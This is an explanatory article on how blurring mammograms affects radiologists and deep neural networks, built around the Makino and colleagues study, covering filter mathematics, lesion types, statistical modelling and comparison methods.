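# How radiologists and neural networks respond to blurred medical images

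## What does blurring take out of a medical image?

Radiologists and deep neural networks both examine medical images for signs of disease. A deep neural network is a computer program that learns from labelled examples, in this case images with a known diagnosis. On some tasks, these programs perform about as well as doctors. Researchers sometimes blur the images and see whose readings change, to find out whether radiologists and networks use the same evidence. Puzzlingly, blur can make a network less accurate on cases that radiologists read the same way as before.

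Blur probably hurts neural networks more than radiologists because the networks rely on fine detail that radiologists can do without, and because networks trained on sharp images lose accuracy on unfamiliar, blurred ones. The evidence is narrow, though. The best direct comparison, *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022), used breast X-rays and found this gap only for soft tissue lesions. Blur hurt both radiologists and networks on microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that show as white specks.

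### Spatial frequency

A digital mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast, stored as a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel. Along a straight line across the image, brightness changes gradually, over centimetres, between fat, which looks dark, and glandular tissue, which looks pale. Where the line crosses a speck of calcium, brightness rises and falls sharply within a fraction of a millimetre. Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image, in cycles per millimetre of tissue, where one cycle is one rise and one fall. A pattern that repeats every 4 mm has a frequency of 0.25 cycles per mm, and one that repeats every 0.2 mm has a frequency of 5 cycles per mm.

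Pixel size limits how fine a pattern an image can hold, because each cycle of the pattern needs at least two pixels, one for its bright half and one for its dark half. The mammography unit in *The effect of breast density on the missed lesion rate*, a study that used an artificial breast, had pixels 0.075 mm wide. The finest pattern its images could hold therefore repeated every 0.15 mm, or about 6.7 cycles per mm.

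Studies of human vision usually measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree of the visual field, because what the eye can resolve depends on how large a detail looks to the viewer. At a distance of 57 cm, one degree covers about 1 cm of screen, so a pattern of 1 cycle per mm shown at life size has a frequency of 10 cycles per degree. A radiologist who zooms in twofold lowers this to 5 cycles per degree without changing the detail in the image.

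Low-pass filtering removes fine detail (high spatial frequencies) and keeps coarse structure (low spatial frequencies). High-pass filtering does the opposite. *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images* (Perfetto, Wilder and Walther, 2020) explains that in photographs of everyday scenes, low frequencies carry overall shape and high frequencies carry edges and contours. The low frequencies also hold far more of the contrast, so a high-pass version of a photograph looks faint unless its contrast is increased.

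### The Gaussian filter, step by step

Gaussian blur is a form of low-pass filtering, and Makino and colleagues applied it in three steps. First, a Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves of brightness, each with its own frequency, direction, strength and position. Adding these waves back together would give the original image. Second, a mask multiplies the strength of each wave by a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 for low-frequency waves and close to 0 for high-frequency ones. Third, the inverse transform adds the weakened waves together to form the blurred image. This method is standard, and Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, teaches frequency-domain filtering among the classical methods of image processing.

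The formula for the mask is

M = exp(−D² / (2·D₀²))

where D is the frequency of a wave and D₀ is the cutoff frequency of the filter. Take D₀ = 1 cycle per mm. A pattern that repeats every 4 mm has D = 0.25, which gives M = exp(−0.031), so it keeps 97% of its contrast. A pattern that repeats every 1 mm sits exactly at the cutoff and keeps 61%. One that repeats every 0.5 mm has D = 2 and keeps 14%. The average brightness of the image has D = 0 and survives untouched, which is why an extremely strong blur ends in a uniform grey and not in black.

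Makino and colleagues express the strength of each blur as filter severity, the wavelength at the cutoff (1/D₀) in millimetres on the breast. They used eight blur levels from 0.17 to 4 mm, plus the unblurred images. The formula gives the following contrast for one of their milder levels, the worked example and their most severe level.

| Pattern repeats every | Severity 0.33 mm | Severity 1 mm | Severity 4 mm |
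|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | over 99% | 97% | 61% |
| 1 mm | 95% | 61% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 mm | 80% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 mm | 26% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Mammograms differ in size and in how much tissue each pixel covers, so the same cutoff in cycles per millimetre corresponds to different numbers of cycles across the image. Makino and colleagues calculate that number by multiplying the cutoff, D₀, by the shorter side of the image in pixels and by the width of a pixel in millimetres. For an image 2,000 pixels on its shorter side with pixels 0.1 mm wide, a cutoff of 1 cycle per mm becomes 200 cycles across that side.

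There is an equivalent way to do all this without any waves. Replace every pixel by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that fall off in a bell curve, and the result is the same blur. The width of the bell is its standard deviation, sigma. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Denoising Low Signal-To-Noise Ratio* (2025), a paper on electron microscope images, gives the Fourier transform of such a bell as exp(−2π²·sigma²·D²). Setting this equal to the mask yields

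sigma = 1 / (2π·D₀)

which for D₀ = 1 cycle per mm is 0.16 mm, about two pixels on the 0.075 mm grid. At the most severe level, 4 mm, sigma is 0.64 mm.

Perfetto and colleagues show that deleting every wave above the cutoff leaves ripples across the image, known as ringing. A Gaussian filter avoids ringing, and Makino and colleagues chose it partly because it leaves no visible artefacts that might distract a radiologist. But it weakens waves gradually instead of cutting them off at a sharp boundary. Its mask never reaches zero, so a severity of 1 mm does not remove everything finer than 1 mm, as the 14% in the worked example shows.

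### Which signs of disease depend on fine detail

Radiologists describe breast findings using terms from BI-RADS, a reporting system of the American College of Radiology. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) reviews the current edition. We can use the paper's definitions to ask what blurring would remove from each type of lesion.

Blurring can do the most harm to microcalcifications, which radiologists judge by their number, shape and clustering. Kaplan and Aydemir report that 50–70% of fine linear or branching calcifications turn out to be malignant, against roughly 7–29% for the other suspicious shapes. Microcalcifications are also tiny. In *Predicting the quality of digital mammography from the perspective of detectability*, Soares, Borges and colleagues (2025) worked with a set that experienced radiologists had classed as small, from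 0.14 to 0.35 mm across. For their own tests, they chose specks of about 0.2 mm because earlier work had found that size hard to detect.

A mass is a lump visible in two different X-ray views, with borders that bulge outwards and a centre denser than its edge. Its outline and density are coarse features that survive a good deal of blur. Its margin is a finer feature, and a spiculated margin, with thin spikes running out into the surrounding tissue, is a strong warning of cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy of digital breast tomosynthesis in combination with 2D mammography* reported that 89 of 92 spiculated masses were malignant, compared with 10 of 102 masses with smooth, well-defined margins. More than half of the masses in that series were cancers, so these rates would not carry over to screening. But the series also suggests that a radiologist might get by without seeing the spikes, because 120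 of 132 irregularly shaped masses and 128 of 147 high-density masses were malignant.

Asymmetries are patches of tissue in one breast that have no counterpart in the other and do not qualify as a mass. Fat runs through them and their borders curve inwards. A radiologist finds them largely by comparing left with right, which depends on coarse structure, but blur still softens their borders and makes them blend into the background. In architectural distortion, the normal pattern of the tissue pulls towards a point with no evident mass. One sign is thin straight lines radiating from that point, and Makino and colleagues note that these lines become difficult to see after filtering.

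A rough calculation shows how the loss of contrast depends on a feature's size and shape. If a speck is modelled as a flat bright disc 0.2 mm across, the blur in the worked example leaves its centre with about 18% of its contrast, because the brightness spreads in every direction. (Soares and colleagues inserted their specks at a contrast of 8%, low enough to make them hard to see; this blur would leave about 1.4%.) A long line of the same width keeps 47%, since its brightness can spread only sideways. A disc 5 mm across, about the size of the artificial masses in the breast phantom study, keeps practically all its contrast at the centre, and only its edge softens, into a slope about 0.4 mm wide. At the most severe level of blur, the speck keeps 1% and the line 12%, while the centre of the large disc keeps over 99%. Real masses lack such tidy profiles and lie among other tissue of similar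 brightness, so blur does make them harder to see, but they lose far less contrast than a speck does.

Radiologists' own judgement is consistent with this. Boita, van Engen and colleagues (2021), in *How does image quality affect radiologists’ perceived ability for image interpretation*, showed fifteen breast radiologists mammograms at seven levels of sharpness, from 1 (the original) to 7 (the blurriest), and asked for the blurriest one they would still accept for interpretation. The median answer was 3.5 for calcifications and 5 for soft tissue cases, some of which were normal mammograms. The radiologists knew where each lesion was, so the study measured what they felt able to read rather than what they would have found.

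Makino and colleagues grouped masses, asymmetries and architectural distortions as soft tissue lesions. They did so partly because malignant cases were scarce and partly because all three spread over a larger area than microcalcifications, so a radiologist has to consider more of the image. Blur affects these lesions to different degrees, and it affects architectural distortion the most.

### How a network learns to read an image

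A deep network starts from the same grid of brightness values. Its first layer typically slides small windows of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies the brightness values by the weights and adds the results, so each window responds strongly to one local pattern, such as an edge or a spot. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, over larger and larger areas. The last layer produces a score that a simple formula converts into a probability of cancer.

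Before training, many or all of the weights are random, so the network's probabilities are worthless. The training program takes an image with a known label, compares the network's probability with the label, and calculates the error as a single number, the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss (backpropagation), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (gradient descent). It repeats these steps many times. Soares and colleagues trained a small network with 1,200 passes through their data. Their network has three hidden layers of 30, 15 and 5 units, and uses measurements of a mammogram to predict how easily microcalcifications would show up in it.

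Makino and colleagues trained their networks on part of a collection of 229,426 screening exams, with labels that recorded whether each breast had a malignant or a benign finding but did not describe spikes, margins or radiating lines. A network trained this way can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, including patterns that no radiologist would accept as evidence. Makino and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma, and whose false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test. Networks also typically take in an image at uniform resolution, whereas a human eye sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze. These are good reasons to suspect that a network might pick up faint, scattered detail that people overlook, but knowing how it was trained is not enough to tell whether it does.

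### What a changed or unchanged answer shows

Blurring can test what information a reader uses, whether the reader is a person or a neural network. Researchers remove one kind of information from an image, leave the rest unchanged, and collect the reader's answer again. They call this controlled change a perturbation. If the answer changes, the reader was using the removed information, and researchers can learn this without looking inside the person or the network.

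A perturbation works best when everyone can say exactly what it removed. For this reason, Makino and colleagues prefer a clearly described loss to a realistic one. Testing a network on images from another hospital is realistic, but nobody knows quite what differs between the two sets of images. Gaussian blur, by contrast, is defined by a formula, and similar blurring occurs in the clinic. *Technical feasibility of automated blur detection in digital mammography* names patient motion and the relaxing of the paddle that compresses the breast as causes of blurred mammograms.

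Even when filtering an image changes a reader's answer, the missing detail may not be the reason, because a filter rarely alters only one thing. Perfetto and colleagues had people sort photographs of scenes into six categories after seeing each for 53 milliseconds. With only the high frequencies left, people sorted 17.3% correctly, which is what guessing would give. When the researchers gave all versions of a photograph the same overall contrast, the figure rose to 53.9%, so the low score had come from the filtered pictures' faintness rather than a lack of useful fine detail. Blurring also makes images look unlike anything in the reader's training, and a reader may do worse for that reason even if the missing detail never mattered.

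If readers give the same answers after an image is blurred, what remained in the image was enough for those readers on those cases. They may still use fine detail when they have it, since two sources of information can substitute for each other. In the same experiment, people sorted 52.3% of the photographs correctly from the low frequencies alone, nearly the same as from the high ones, so either band could support a fair number of correct answers without the other. Accuracy may also stay the same while the task gets harder. Perfetto and colleagues describe earlier research on object recognition in which removing fine detail left performance unchanged. Later researchers attributed that result to the images used, and another experiment had found that people responded more slowly. Makino and colleagues write that radiologists "ignored" the high frequencies in soft tissue lesions, but "did not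 need" would be closer to what such a test can establish.

Averaging over a group of lesions may also hide a loss. Makino and colleagues counted 21 masses, 12 asymmetries and only 4 architectural distortions among the malignant breasts in their study. If blur had made the radiologists miss all four distortions, the overall result for soft tissue lesions might have changed very little.

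## How can radiologists and networks be compared on the same blurred images?

A network can read one mammogram at nine levels of blur without any answer influencing the next, because it keeps no memory of earlier images. A radiologist who has found a mass on a sharp image will probably remember it when a blurred copy appears. If radiologists read every case at every level, researchers could mistake memory for an ability to read blurred images. Radiologists also get tired, and a complete set of readings in the mammography study would have meant 6,480 exams for each of them. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that researchers can put an algorithm through many trials without worrying about fatigue.

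### One reading per exam

Makino and colleagues had ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams once. For each radiologist and exam, they picked one of nine levels at random (eight blurs and the sharp original) and applied it to all the images in the exam. One radiologist might see an exam sharp while another saw it blurred at a severity of 4 mm. The radiologists chose their own equipment and techniques, and answered yes or no to whether each breast had a malignant lesion.

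Random assignment spreads hard cases and radiologists' fatigue over all the blur levels, so neither can explain a consistent difference between levels. It also leaves gaps in the data, because each radiologist read only about 80 exams at each level. For any given exam and level, there is a 31% chance that none of the ten radiologists read that combination. Makino and colleagues trained five copies of each network from different random starting weights, and every copy read all 720 exams at all nine levels, so the network data have no such gaps.

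Because of the random assignment, comparing the radiologists' raw hit rates (the share of cancers they called malignant) at each blur level would be fair but very noisy. With 30 malignant soft tissue cases and ten radiologists, each level gets about 33 readings of these cancers. A hit rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 12, so a real drop of ten points would usually go unnoticed. Makino and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate the missing answers and to separate the effect of blur from the difficulty of the case and the habits of the reader.

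### A model of each yes-or-no call

The model treats each answer as the toss of a weighted coin:

probability of a malignant call = logistic(b + μ + γ + ν)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It turns zero into 0.50, large positive numbers into values close to 1, and large negative numbers into values close to 0.

| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| b | How readily readers call this group of lesions malignant in general |
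| μ | Whatever makes this particular breast look more or less suspicious than others in its group |
| γ | The effect of this level of blur on this group of lesions |
| ν | How far this reader's readiness to call this group malignant differs from other readers' |

Makino and colleagues sorted the breasts into five groups to separate different types of lesion, but they drew conclusions only about the group with clear microcalcifications and the group with clear soft tissue lesions.

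γ measures predictive confidence. If the other three terms add up to 0, the reader calls the breast malignant with a probability of 0.50 when γ is 0 and 0.27 when γ is −1. For a less suspicious breast, where the other terms add up to −2, the same change in γ lowers the probability from 0.12 to 0.05. In both cases, the odds of a malignant call fall to 37% of what they were. For benign lesions, a negative γ would be an improvement, because it means fewer malignant calls.

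The formula's simplicity limits what it can detect. It has one γ for all ten radiologists, so if blur badly hurt the performance of two of them, their losses would be averaged with the other eight readers' results. It also has one γ for every lesion in a group, whether a mass or an architectural distortion, malignant or benign. For example, if readers call 70% of a group's cancers and 20% of its benign lesions malignant, a γ of −1 lowers these rates to 46% and 8%, assuming that suspicion doesn't vary among the cancers or among the benign lesions. Both rates move in the same direction, so the formula cannot represent a blur that makes cancers look less suspicious and benign lesions more suspicious. Makino and colleagues tried several versions of the model and kept the one with the highest marginal likelihood, a score that rises with better fit and falls with needless complexity. With data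 this sparse, a more detailed version might have scored lower even if it was closer to the truth.

### From confidence to correctness

Class separability measures how well a reader's predictions distinguish malignant from non-malignant cases. Makino and colleagues measure it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the predictions for the two groups. This distance is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of each group that score above the threshold. It is 0 when the two groups have identical score distributions and 1 when their scores do not overlap.

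For yes-or-no answers, this distance is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (the share of non-malignant cases that the reader called malignant). A radiologist who calls 70% of cancers and 20% of other cases malignant scores 0.5. One who calls every case malignant catches every cancer but scores 0, because the hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%.

Most of the radiologists' answers were missing, so Makino and colleagues simulated a complete set to calculate the distance. They fitted the model to the real answers, which gave them a posterior distribution, the range of values for b, μ, γ and ν that fit both the data and their starting assumptions. They drew values from this distribution, used the formula to find the probability of a malignant call for each reader, breast and blur level, and generated a yes or no from each probability. They could then use the simulated answers to calculate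 the distance, and repeat the process with new draws. They did the same for the networks, although the networks' answers were complete.

Networks give scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers, and a raw score of 0.3 may not mean a 30% chance of cancer. Makino and colleagues corrected the scores with Dirichlet calibration, which uses logistic regression on a separate set of exams to match scores to the true labels. They then entered each calibrated score into the model as a fractional answer, so 0.3 counted as 0.3 of a yes and 0.7 of a no.

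This puts radiologists and networks into the same formula but does not make their results directly comparable. For example, a network might give every cancer a calibrated score of 0.30 and every healthy breast 0.02. Any threshold between those scores would separate the cases without error. But if the model reproduces the scores as probabilities, the simulated answers are "malignant" for 30% of the cancers and 2% of the healthy breasts, a distance of only 0.28. A radiologist with the same ability could reach a distance close to 1 by calling all the cancers malignant and none of the healthy breasts.

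For this kind of reason, Makino and colleagues avoid ranking radiologists against networks. They compare each group's results on blurred images with its own results on sharp ones, and then compare how the two groups' results changed.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Makino and colleagues gave every term in the model a standard normal prior, a bell curve centred on 0 with about 95% of its weight between −2 and 2. This keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data, but it also pulls them towards zero. The resulting estimate is roughly the estimate from the data alone divided by 1 plus its squared standard error. For example, a γ of −1 becomes −0.8 if its standard error is 0.5, and −0.5 if its standard error is 1.

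The prior has a stronger pull on the radiologists' results because they supplied about 1,600 breast readings at each blur level, compared with 7,200 from the five networks. It therefore favours the result reported for soft tissue lesions, that blur affects networks but not radiologists. For microcalcifications, malignant cases were just as scarce and the prior was the same, yet the radiologists' confidence still fell. So the prior is unlikely to have hidden a large effect for soft tissue lesions, but it could have hidden a modest one.

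The prior also influences where zero lies on the γ scale. Adding 1 to b and subtracting 1 from γ at all nine levels leaves every probability unchanged. The data can show how γ differs between levels, but only the prior fixes its absolute value. The safest comparison is therefore between γ for blurred images and γ for sharp ones. Makino and colleagues instead report the probability that γ is above zero, which is a slightly different measure.

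The estimates may also be less certain than reported. Calculating the posterior exactly was impractical, so Makino and colleagues approximated it with independent bell curves, one for each unknown (the mean-field approximation). This method tends to make estimates look more precise than they are when a change in one unknown can offset a change in another, as with b and γ.

The p-values for class separability have a more serious problem. Makino and colleagues took the distances simulated for a blurred level and those simulated for sharp images, and used a one-tailed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to ask whether the blurred ones were lower. For two collections of n independent draws, the p-value of such a test is roughly

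p ≈ exp(−n·D²)

where D is the largest gap between the two collections. Suppose D is 0.1. With 100 draws from each, p is 0.37, which nobody would call significant. With 1,000 draws, it is 0.00005. The radiologists have not read a single extra mammogram, and the computer has merely generated more numbers. Makino and colleagues do not give the number of draws in the main text of their article, so these p-values say little about the strength of the evidence. A better measure would be the share of draws in which separability is lower on blurred images than on sharp ones, since that share settles down as the draws increase.

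A clear change in only one group also does not prove that the two groups changed by different amounts. If γ is −1.0 for networks with a standard error of 0.3, and −0.5 for radiologists with a standard error of 0.4, only the networks' drop is statistically clear. But the difference between the drops is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5, which could easily be due to chance. Testing that difference directly would still follow the rule of comparing each group with itself.

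### Other ways to score a reader

Hit rate minus false-alarm rate mixes up how well readers recognise cancer with how willing they are to call it. Researchers in perception often use d-prime (d′) to separate the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader with 70% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.37. When a γ of −1 lowers those rates to 46% and 8%, d′ falls only to about 1.3, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance falls by a quarter, from 0.50 to 0.38. Much of the apparent loss comes from the reader being more cautious. Blurring might well make radiologists more cautious, and it might lower all of a network's scores, so it would help to report d′ alongside the distance. The weakness of d′ is that it assumes the evidence follows a bell curve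 with the same spread for both groups of cases.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve also doesn't depend on how willing a radiologist or network is to call a case malignant. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area beneath it is the chance that a random malignant case scores higher than a random non-malignant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network with scores of 0.30 and 0.02 would get 1. But the radiologists in the mammography study gave only yes-or-no answers, which fix a single point on the curve. If that point is 70% hits and 20% false alarms, joining it to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.75, while assuming the same bell curves as d′ gives 0.83. Researchers can avoid guessing the curve's shape by asking radiologists for a graded rating.

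Any measure would give somewhat different results with other radiologists or other cases. *Comparing human and AI performance in medical machine learning* describes an open-source library for the Obuchowski–Rockette–Hillis method, a standard way of analysing studies in which several readers interpret the same cases. The library can compare an algorithm with a panel of readers, and it includes a non-inferiority test, in which researchers state in advance how large a loss in performance would matter and then check whether the data rule out a loss that large. This test would suit the claim that radiologists manage without fine detail, because a small study can easily miss a real loss.

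The drop in plain accuracy at each blur level is the easiest measure to understand, and it works well when every category is about equally common, but badly in breast screening. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts in the mammography study had cancer, so a reader who called every breast healthy would be 96% accurate.

Accuracy also does not show whether two readers fail on the same cases. Blur might lower both a radiologist and a network from 80% to 70% correct while making them miss different lesions. Researchers can count how often both are right or both are wrong, and compare the result with chance. Two readers who are each 80% correct would match on 68% of cases even if their errors were unrelated, so only agreement above that level suggests that the same cases are hard for both. The mammography data would allow this analysis because the networks read every exam at every blur level, so each radiologist's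 answer can be paired with one from each network. Makino and colleagues have published both sets of predictions.

### Masking detail with noise

Researchers can also cover up detail instead of removing it. In critical-band masking, a technique from hearing research, they add random noise to one range of spatial frequencies at a time and measure how much a reader can tolerate. If a little noise in one range ruins performance, the reader was probably relying on information in that range.

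Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, compared 14 people with 76 networks. They took 1,100 photographs of everyday things like bears, boats and clocks, converted them to greyscale and cut their contrast to 20%. They then added noise at up to four strengths in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide, so its highest frequency was double its lowest. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength that cut accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve through the results. The curve's width shows the range of frequencies at which noise reduces accuracy, which they call the person's or network's channel.

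The human channel, the range of frequencies at which noise substantially harmed performance, was 1.00 octave wide, or a factor of two in frequency. The networks' channels were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, or factors of about 5 to 63. Some noise, both coarse and fine, therefore made networks fail but left people's answers unchanged. The widest channel belonged to a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors, and this training had left it more sensitive to noise.

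These results support the broad idea that networks are sensitive to frequencies that people can do without, and they come from far more networks than the mammography study used. They do not carry over directly to radiology, because the participants were online workers sorting familiar objects, which is a different task from finding a faint mass in breast tissue. Subramanian and colleagues also note that filtering and masking give different results in people. Noise adds a new pattern to the image, which could confuse a network even at frequencies it did not use in the original image. The people also had 50 practice trials with feedback on noisy pictures, while the networks had none.

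### Making the comparison fair

Small differences in test conditions can change the result. When Subramanian and colleagues skipped a routine step that adjusts each image's brightness values to match the networks' training data, only 20 of the 76 networks passed 50% accuracy, even without noise. A researcher who overlooked that step might have concluded that most networks cannot recognise low-contrast objects.

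Chaz Firestone (2020) distinguishes performance, what a system does in a particular test, from competence, what it is capable of. A person and a network may have similar competence but perform differently because the test suits one of them better. According to Makino and colleagues, he suggests making the conditions for people more like those for machines, or vice versa.

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give similar advice and show how easily researchers can go wrong without it. They trained a widely used network, ResNet-50, to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline. It got 99.95% right, against 88% for people on a version of the same task. This high score didn't show that the network had learned what "closed" means, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the width or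 colour of the lines. People did just as well with white lines as with black ones. Funke and colleagues then trained another network that could use only small patches of the picture, 33 pixels across. It still got close to 90%, mostly by detecting the loose end of a short line, a local cue that people would be unlikely to think of in a task that seems to require looking at the whole picture.

Earlier researchers found that networks did poorly at judging whether two shapes were the same, and suggested that networks might need feedback connections like those in the brain. Funke and colleagues later got high accuracy from a network without such connections by training it on everyday photographs and then on 28,000 examples of each problem. People bring a lifetime of visual experience to such tests, so a gap between people and a network may come from training rather than from a lasting difference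 in how they see.

The same concern applies to blur, because radiologists have seen blurred images before and a network trained only on sharp images has not. Retraining radiologists on heavily blurred mammograms is impractical, so Makino and colleagues also tested networks trained on blurred images. They used two kinds of network because radiologists both zoom in on suspicious areas and look at several images together. One network could zoom but took one image at a time, and the other took several images at once but could not zoom.

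Makino and colleagues also checked that radiologists could see the blur, since an invisible change shouldn't be expected to affect a person's answers. Earlier research had found that radiologists notice simulated motion blur from 0.4 mm of movement, and the team writes that its conclusions hold without the three blur levels with severities below 0.4 mm. But filter severity and distance moved are different quantities. Movement that smears each point evenly over 0.4 mm spreads it about as far in the direction of movement as a Gaussian filter with a severity of 0.7 mm. Some of the levels just above 0.4 mm may therefore have been hard to see too.

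Funke and colleagues also warn against treating human vision as the standard for interpreting a machine. In a 2020 preprint of the mammography study, Makino and colleagues called the fine detail that networks used in soft tissue lesions "spurious" because radiologists did not need it. But a pattern can be a real sign of cancer even if radiologists have never learned to use it. Makino and colleagues had accepted this possibility for microcalcifications, where they suggested that the networks' extra features might be new markers of disease. They dropped the word "spurious" from the published article.

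## What did blurring do to ten radiologists and two kinds of network reading mammograms?

Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse at recognising malignant microcalcifications. With soft tissue lesions, it made the networks worse but barely changed the radiologists' answers. Makino and colleagues found this pattern with two differently designed networks, but the soft tissue result comes from only 30 malignant cases from one hospital system.

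### The exams

In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, Wu, Phang and colleagues (2019) had already compared a network with 14 readers on sharp images from the same 720 exams. They picked 368 exams at random from women who had a biopsy soon after screening and 372 from women who did not, then set aside 20 of the 740 for practice.

This mixture contains far more cancer than ordinary screening does. Malignant breasts make up 4.3% of it, compared with about 0.2% of the full test set of 14,148 exams. Makino and colleagues included all 62 malignant breasts from that test set, and could not have added more without using exams that had trained or tuned the networks.

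The main results exclude some of these cancers. When radiologists reviewed the biopsied exams alongside the pathology reports, they could not see the lesion on the mammogram in about a third of them. Doctors had found those lesions with ultrasound or MRI. Makino and colleagues put these breasts in a separate group. They list 26 malignant microcalcifications and 37 malignant soft tissue lesions, but count only 30 soft tissue cases, presumably because some breasts had several lesions or an unclear mixture of types.

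### How the two networks examine a mammogram

A standard screening exam has two X-ray images of each breast, one from above and one from the side. Wu and colleagues built the deep multi-view classifier (DMV) to take all four images together. A 22-layer network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. DMV joins the lists for the left and right breasts as seen from above, and two more layers convert them into probabilities of a benign and a malignant finding in each breast. It does the same with the two side views, then averages the two sets of probabilities. DMV can therefore compare the left and right breasts, but it combines the two views only in the final averaging step.

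The globally-aware multiple instance classifier (GMIC) takes one image at a time and looks more closely at parts of it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*, describe three steps:

1. A small network scans the whole image, 2,944 by 1,920 pixels, and produces two coarse maps, one of possible benign lesions and one of possible malignant ones. Each cell of a map covers 64 by 64 pixels.
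2. The program adds the maps together and cuts out the square of 256 by 256 pixels with the highest total. It sets that area of the map to zero, so that it won't choose the same place again, and repeats the search until it has a fixed number of patches. A larger network then examines each patch and gives more weight to the informative ones.
3. A final layer combines the results from the whole image with those from the patches into a probability of malignancy.

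Both networks worked well on sharp images. In the full test set, GMIC's area under the ROC curve for malignant findings was 0.93. DMV's was 0.840 from the images alone and 0.895 with an extra network that searched for suspicious patches. Makino and colleagues describe DMV as unable to zoom in, which suggests that they used the version without the extra network.

Shen and colleagues kept the images at full resolution because shrinking them distorts the margins of lesions and blurs small microcalcifications. Networks built this way would be expected to make some use of fine detail. Surprisingly, the blurring study found that they needed it for lesions that radiologists could judge without it.

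### Microcalcifications

The table gives the results for GMIC trained on sharp images. Makino and colleagues treat GMIC as their main network and report the same conclusions for DMV.

| Lesion and measure | Radiologists | GMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications, confidence | Fell, then levelled off under the heaviest blur | Fell, and kept falling under the heaviest blur |
| Microcalcifications, separability | Fell steadily under milder blur, then levelled off | Held steady under milder blur, then fell |
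| Soft tissue lesions, confidence | Almost no change | Fell |
| Soft tissue lesions, separability | Almost no change | Fell |

The text of the article describes these changes without giving their sizes, which appear only in graphs.

For microcalcifications, blur began to affect the radiologists' separability at a milder level than it did GMIC's. This runs against the simple claim that blur hurts networks more than radiologists.

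The radiologists' results fit the way specks fade. By the same calculation, a speck 0.2 mm across keeps about 84% of its contrast at a severity of 0.33 mm, but almost none at 4 mm. Once the specks have merged with the background, more blur makes little difference to a radiologist who relies on them. The network's later decline might mean that it also used coarser patterns, which only heavy blur removes. Alternatively, heavily blurred images may have been too unlike its training images.

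In their 2020 preprint, Makino and colleagues took the different ranges of blur as a sign that radiologists and networks used different fine details to find microcalcifications. In the published article, they call this inconclusive. The later view is safer because, with at most 26 malignant cases, the ten radiologists supplied about 29 readings of these cancers at each level of blur, so chance could easily shift the point at which their results appear to level off.

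### Soft tissue lesions

Blur lowered GMIC's confidence and separability for soft tissue lesions but barely changed the radiologists'. Makino and colleagues conclude that GMIC and radiologists use different features to detect these lesions. They sometimes call radiologists "invariant" to the blur, but their other description, "almost no effect", is better supported by a sample of 30 cancers.

Two features of GMIC's design may partly explain how blur affected it. GMIC never processes both breasts at once, so it can't compare left with right, as radiologists do to find asymmetries, and may have to depend on local detail. Blur could also lead it to cut out the wrong patches, and could remove detail from the right ones. Neither feature can be the whole explanation, because Makino and colleagues report that blur affected DMV in the same way, and DMV compares left with right and doesn't choose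 patches.

DMV is only a limited check, however, because the same research group developed both networks and trained them on the same exams. GMIC's whole-image network has the same basic design as the one DMV applies to each view, and Makino and colleagues started both from weights already trained to predict radiologists' BI-RADS assessments. A network from another laboratory, trained on other data, would be a much stronger test of whether the result is general.

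A network could also lose more performance to blurring than radiologists do and still read blurred images as well as they do. Shen and colleagues found that GMIC's area under the curve on sharp images was 0.11 higher than the radiologists' average. Suppose that GMIC used the same coarse signs as radiologists and gained its lead from fine detail. Blurring would then remove that lead without affecting the radiologists, leaving the two about level. Makino and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking the two, so their conclusions leave this possibility open.

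Radiologists also had fewer correct detections to lose to blurring. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, they caught 62.1% of cancers on sharp images. If they did about as well on soft tissue lesions, each would have missed roughly 11 of the 30 before any blurring, leaving about 19 that blurring could make them miss.

### What happens when the lesions are pooled

When Makino and colleagues merged microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions into one group, radiologists and networks seemed about equally robust to blur, in both confidence and separability. If they had not also analysed the two lesion types separately, they would have missed the difference between radiologists and networks.

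An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose blur lowers the radiologists' hit rate by 30 percentage points for 26 microcalcifications but does not change it for 30 soft tissue lesions. Suppose it also lowers a network's hit rate by 12 points for the microcalcifications and 15 for the soft tissue lesions. Averaged over all 56 cancers, both lose about 14 points, because the radiologists' larger loss on microcalcifications offsets the network's larger loss on soft tissue lesions.

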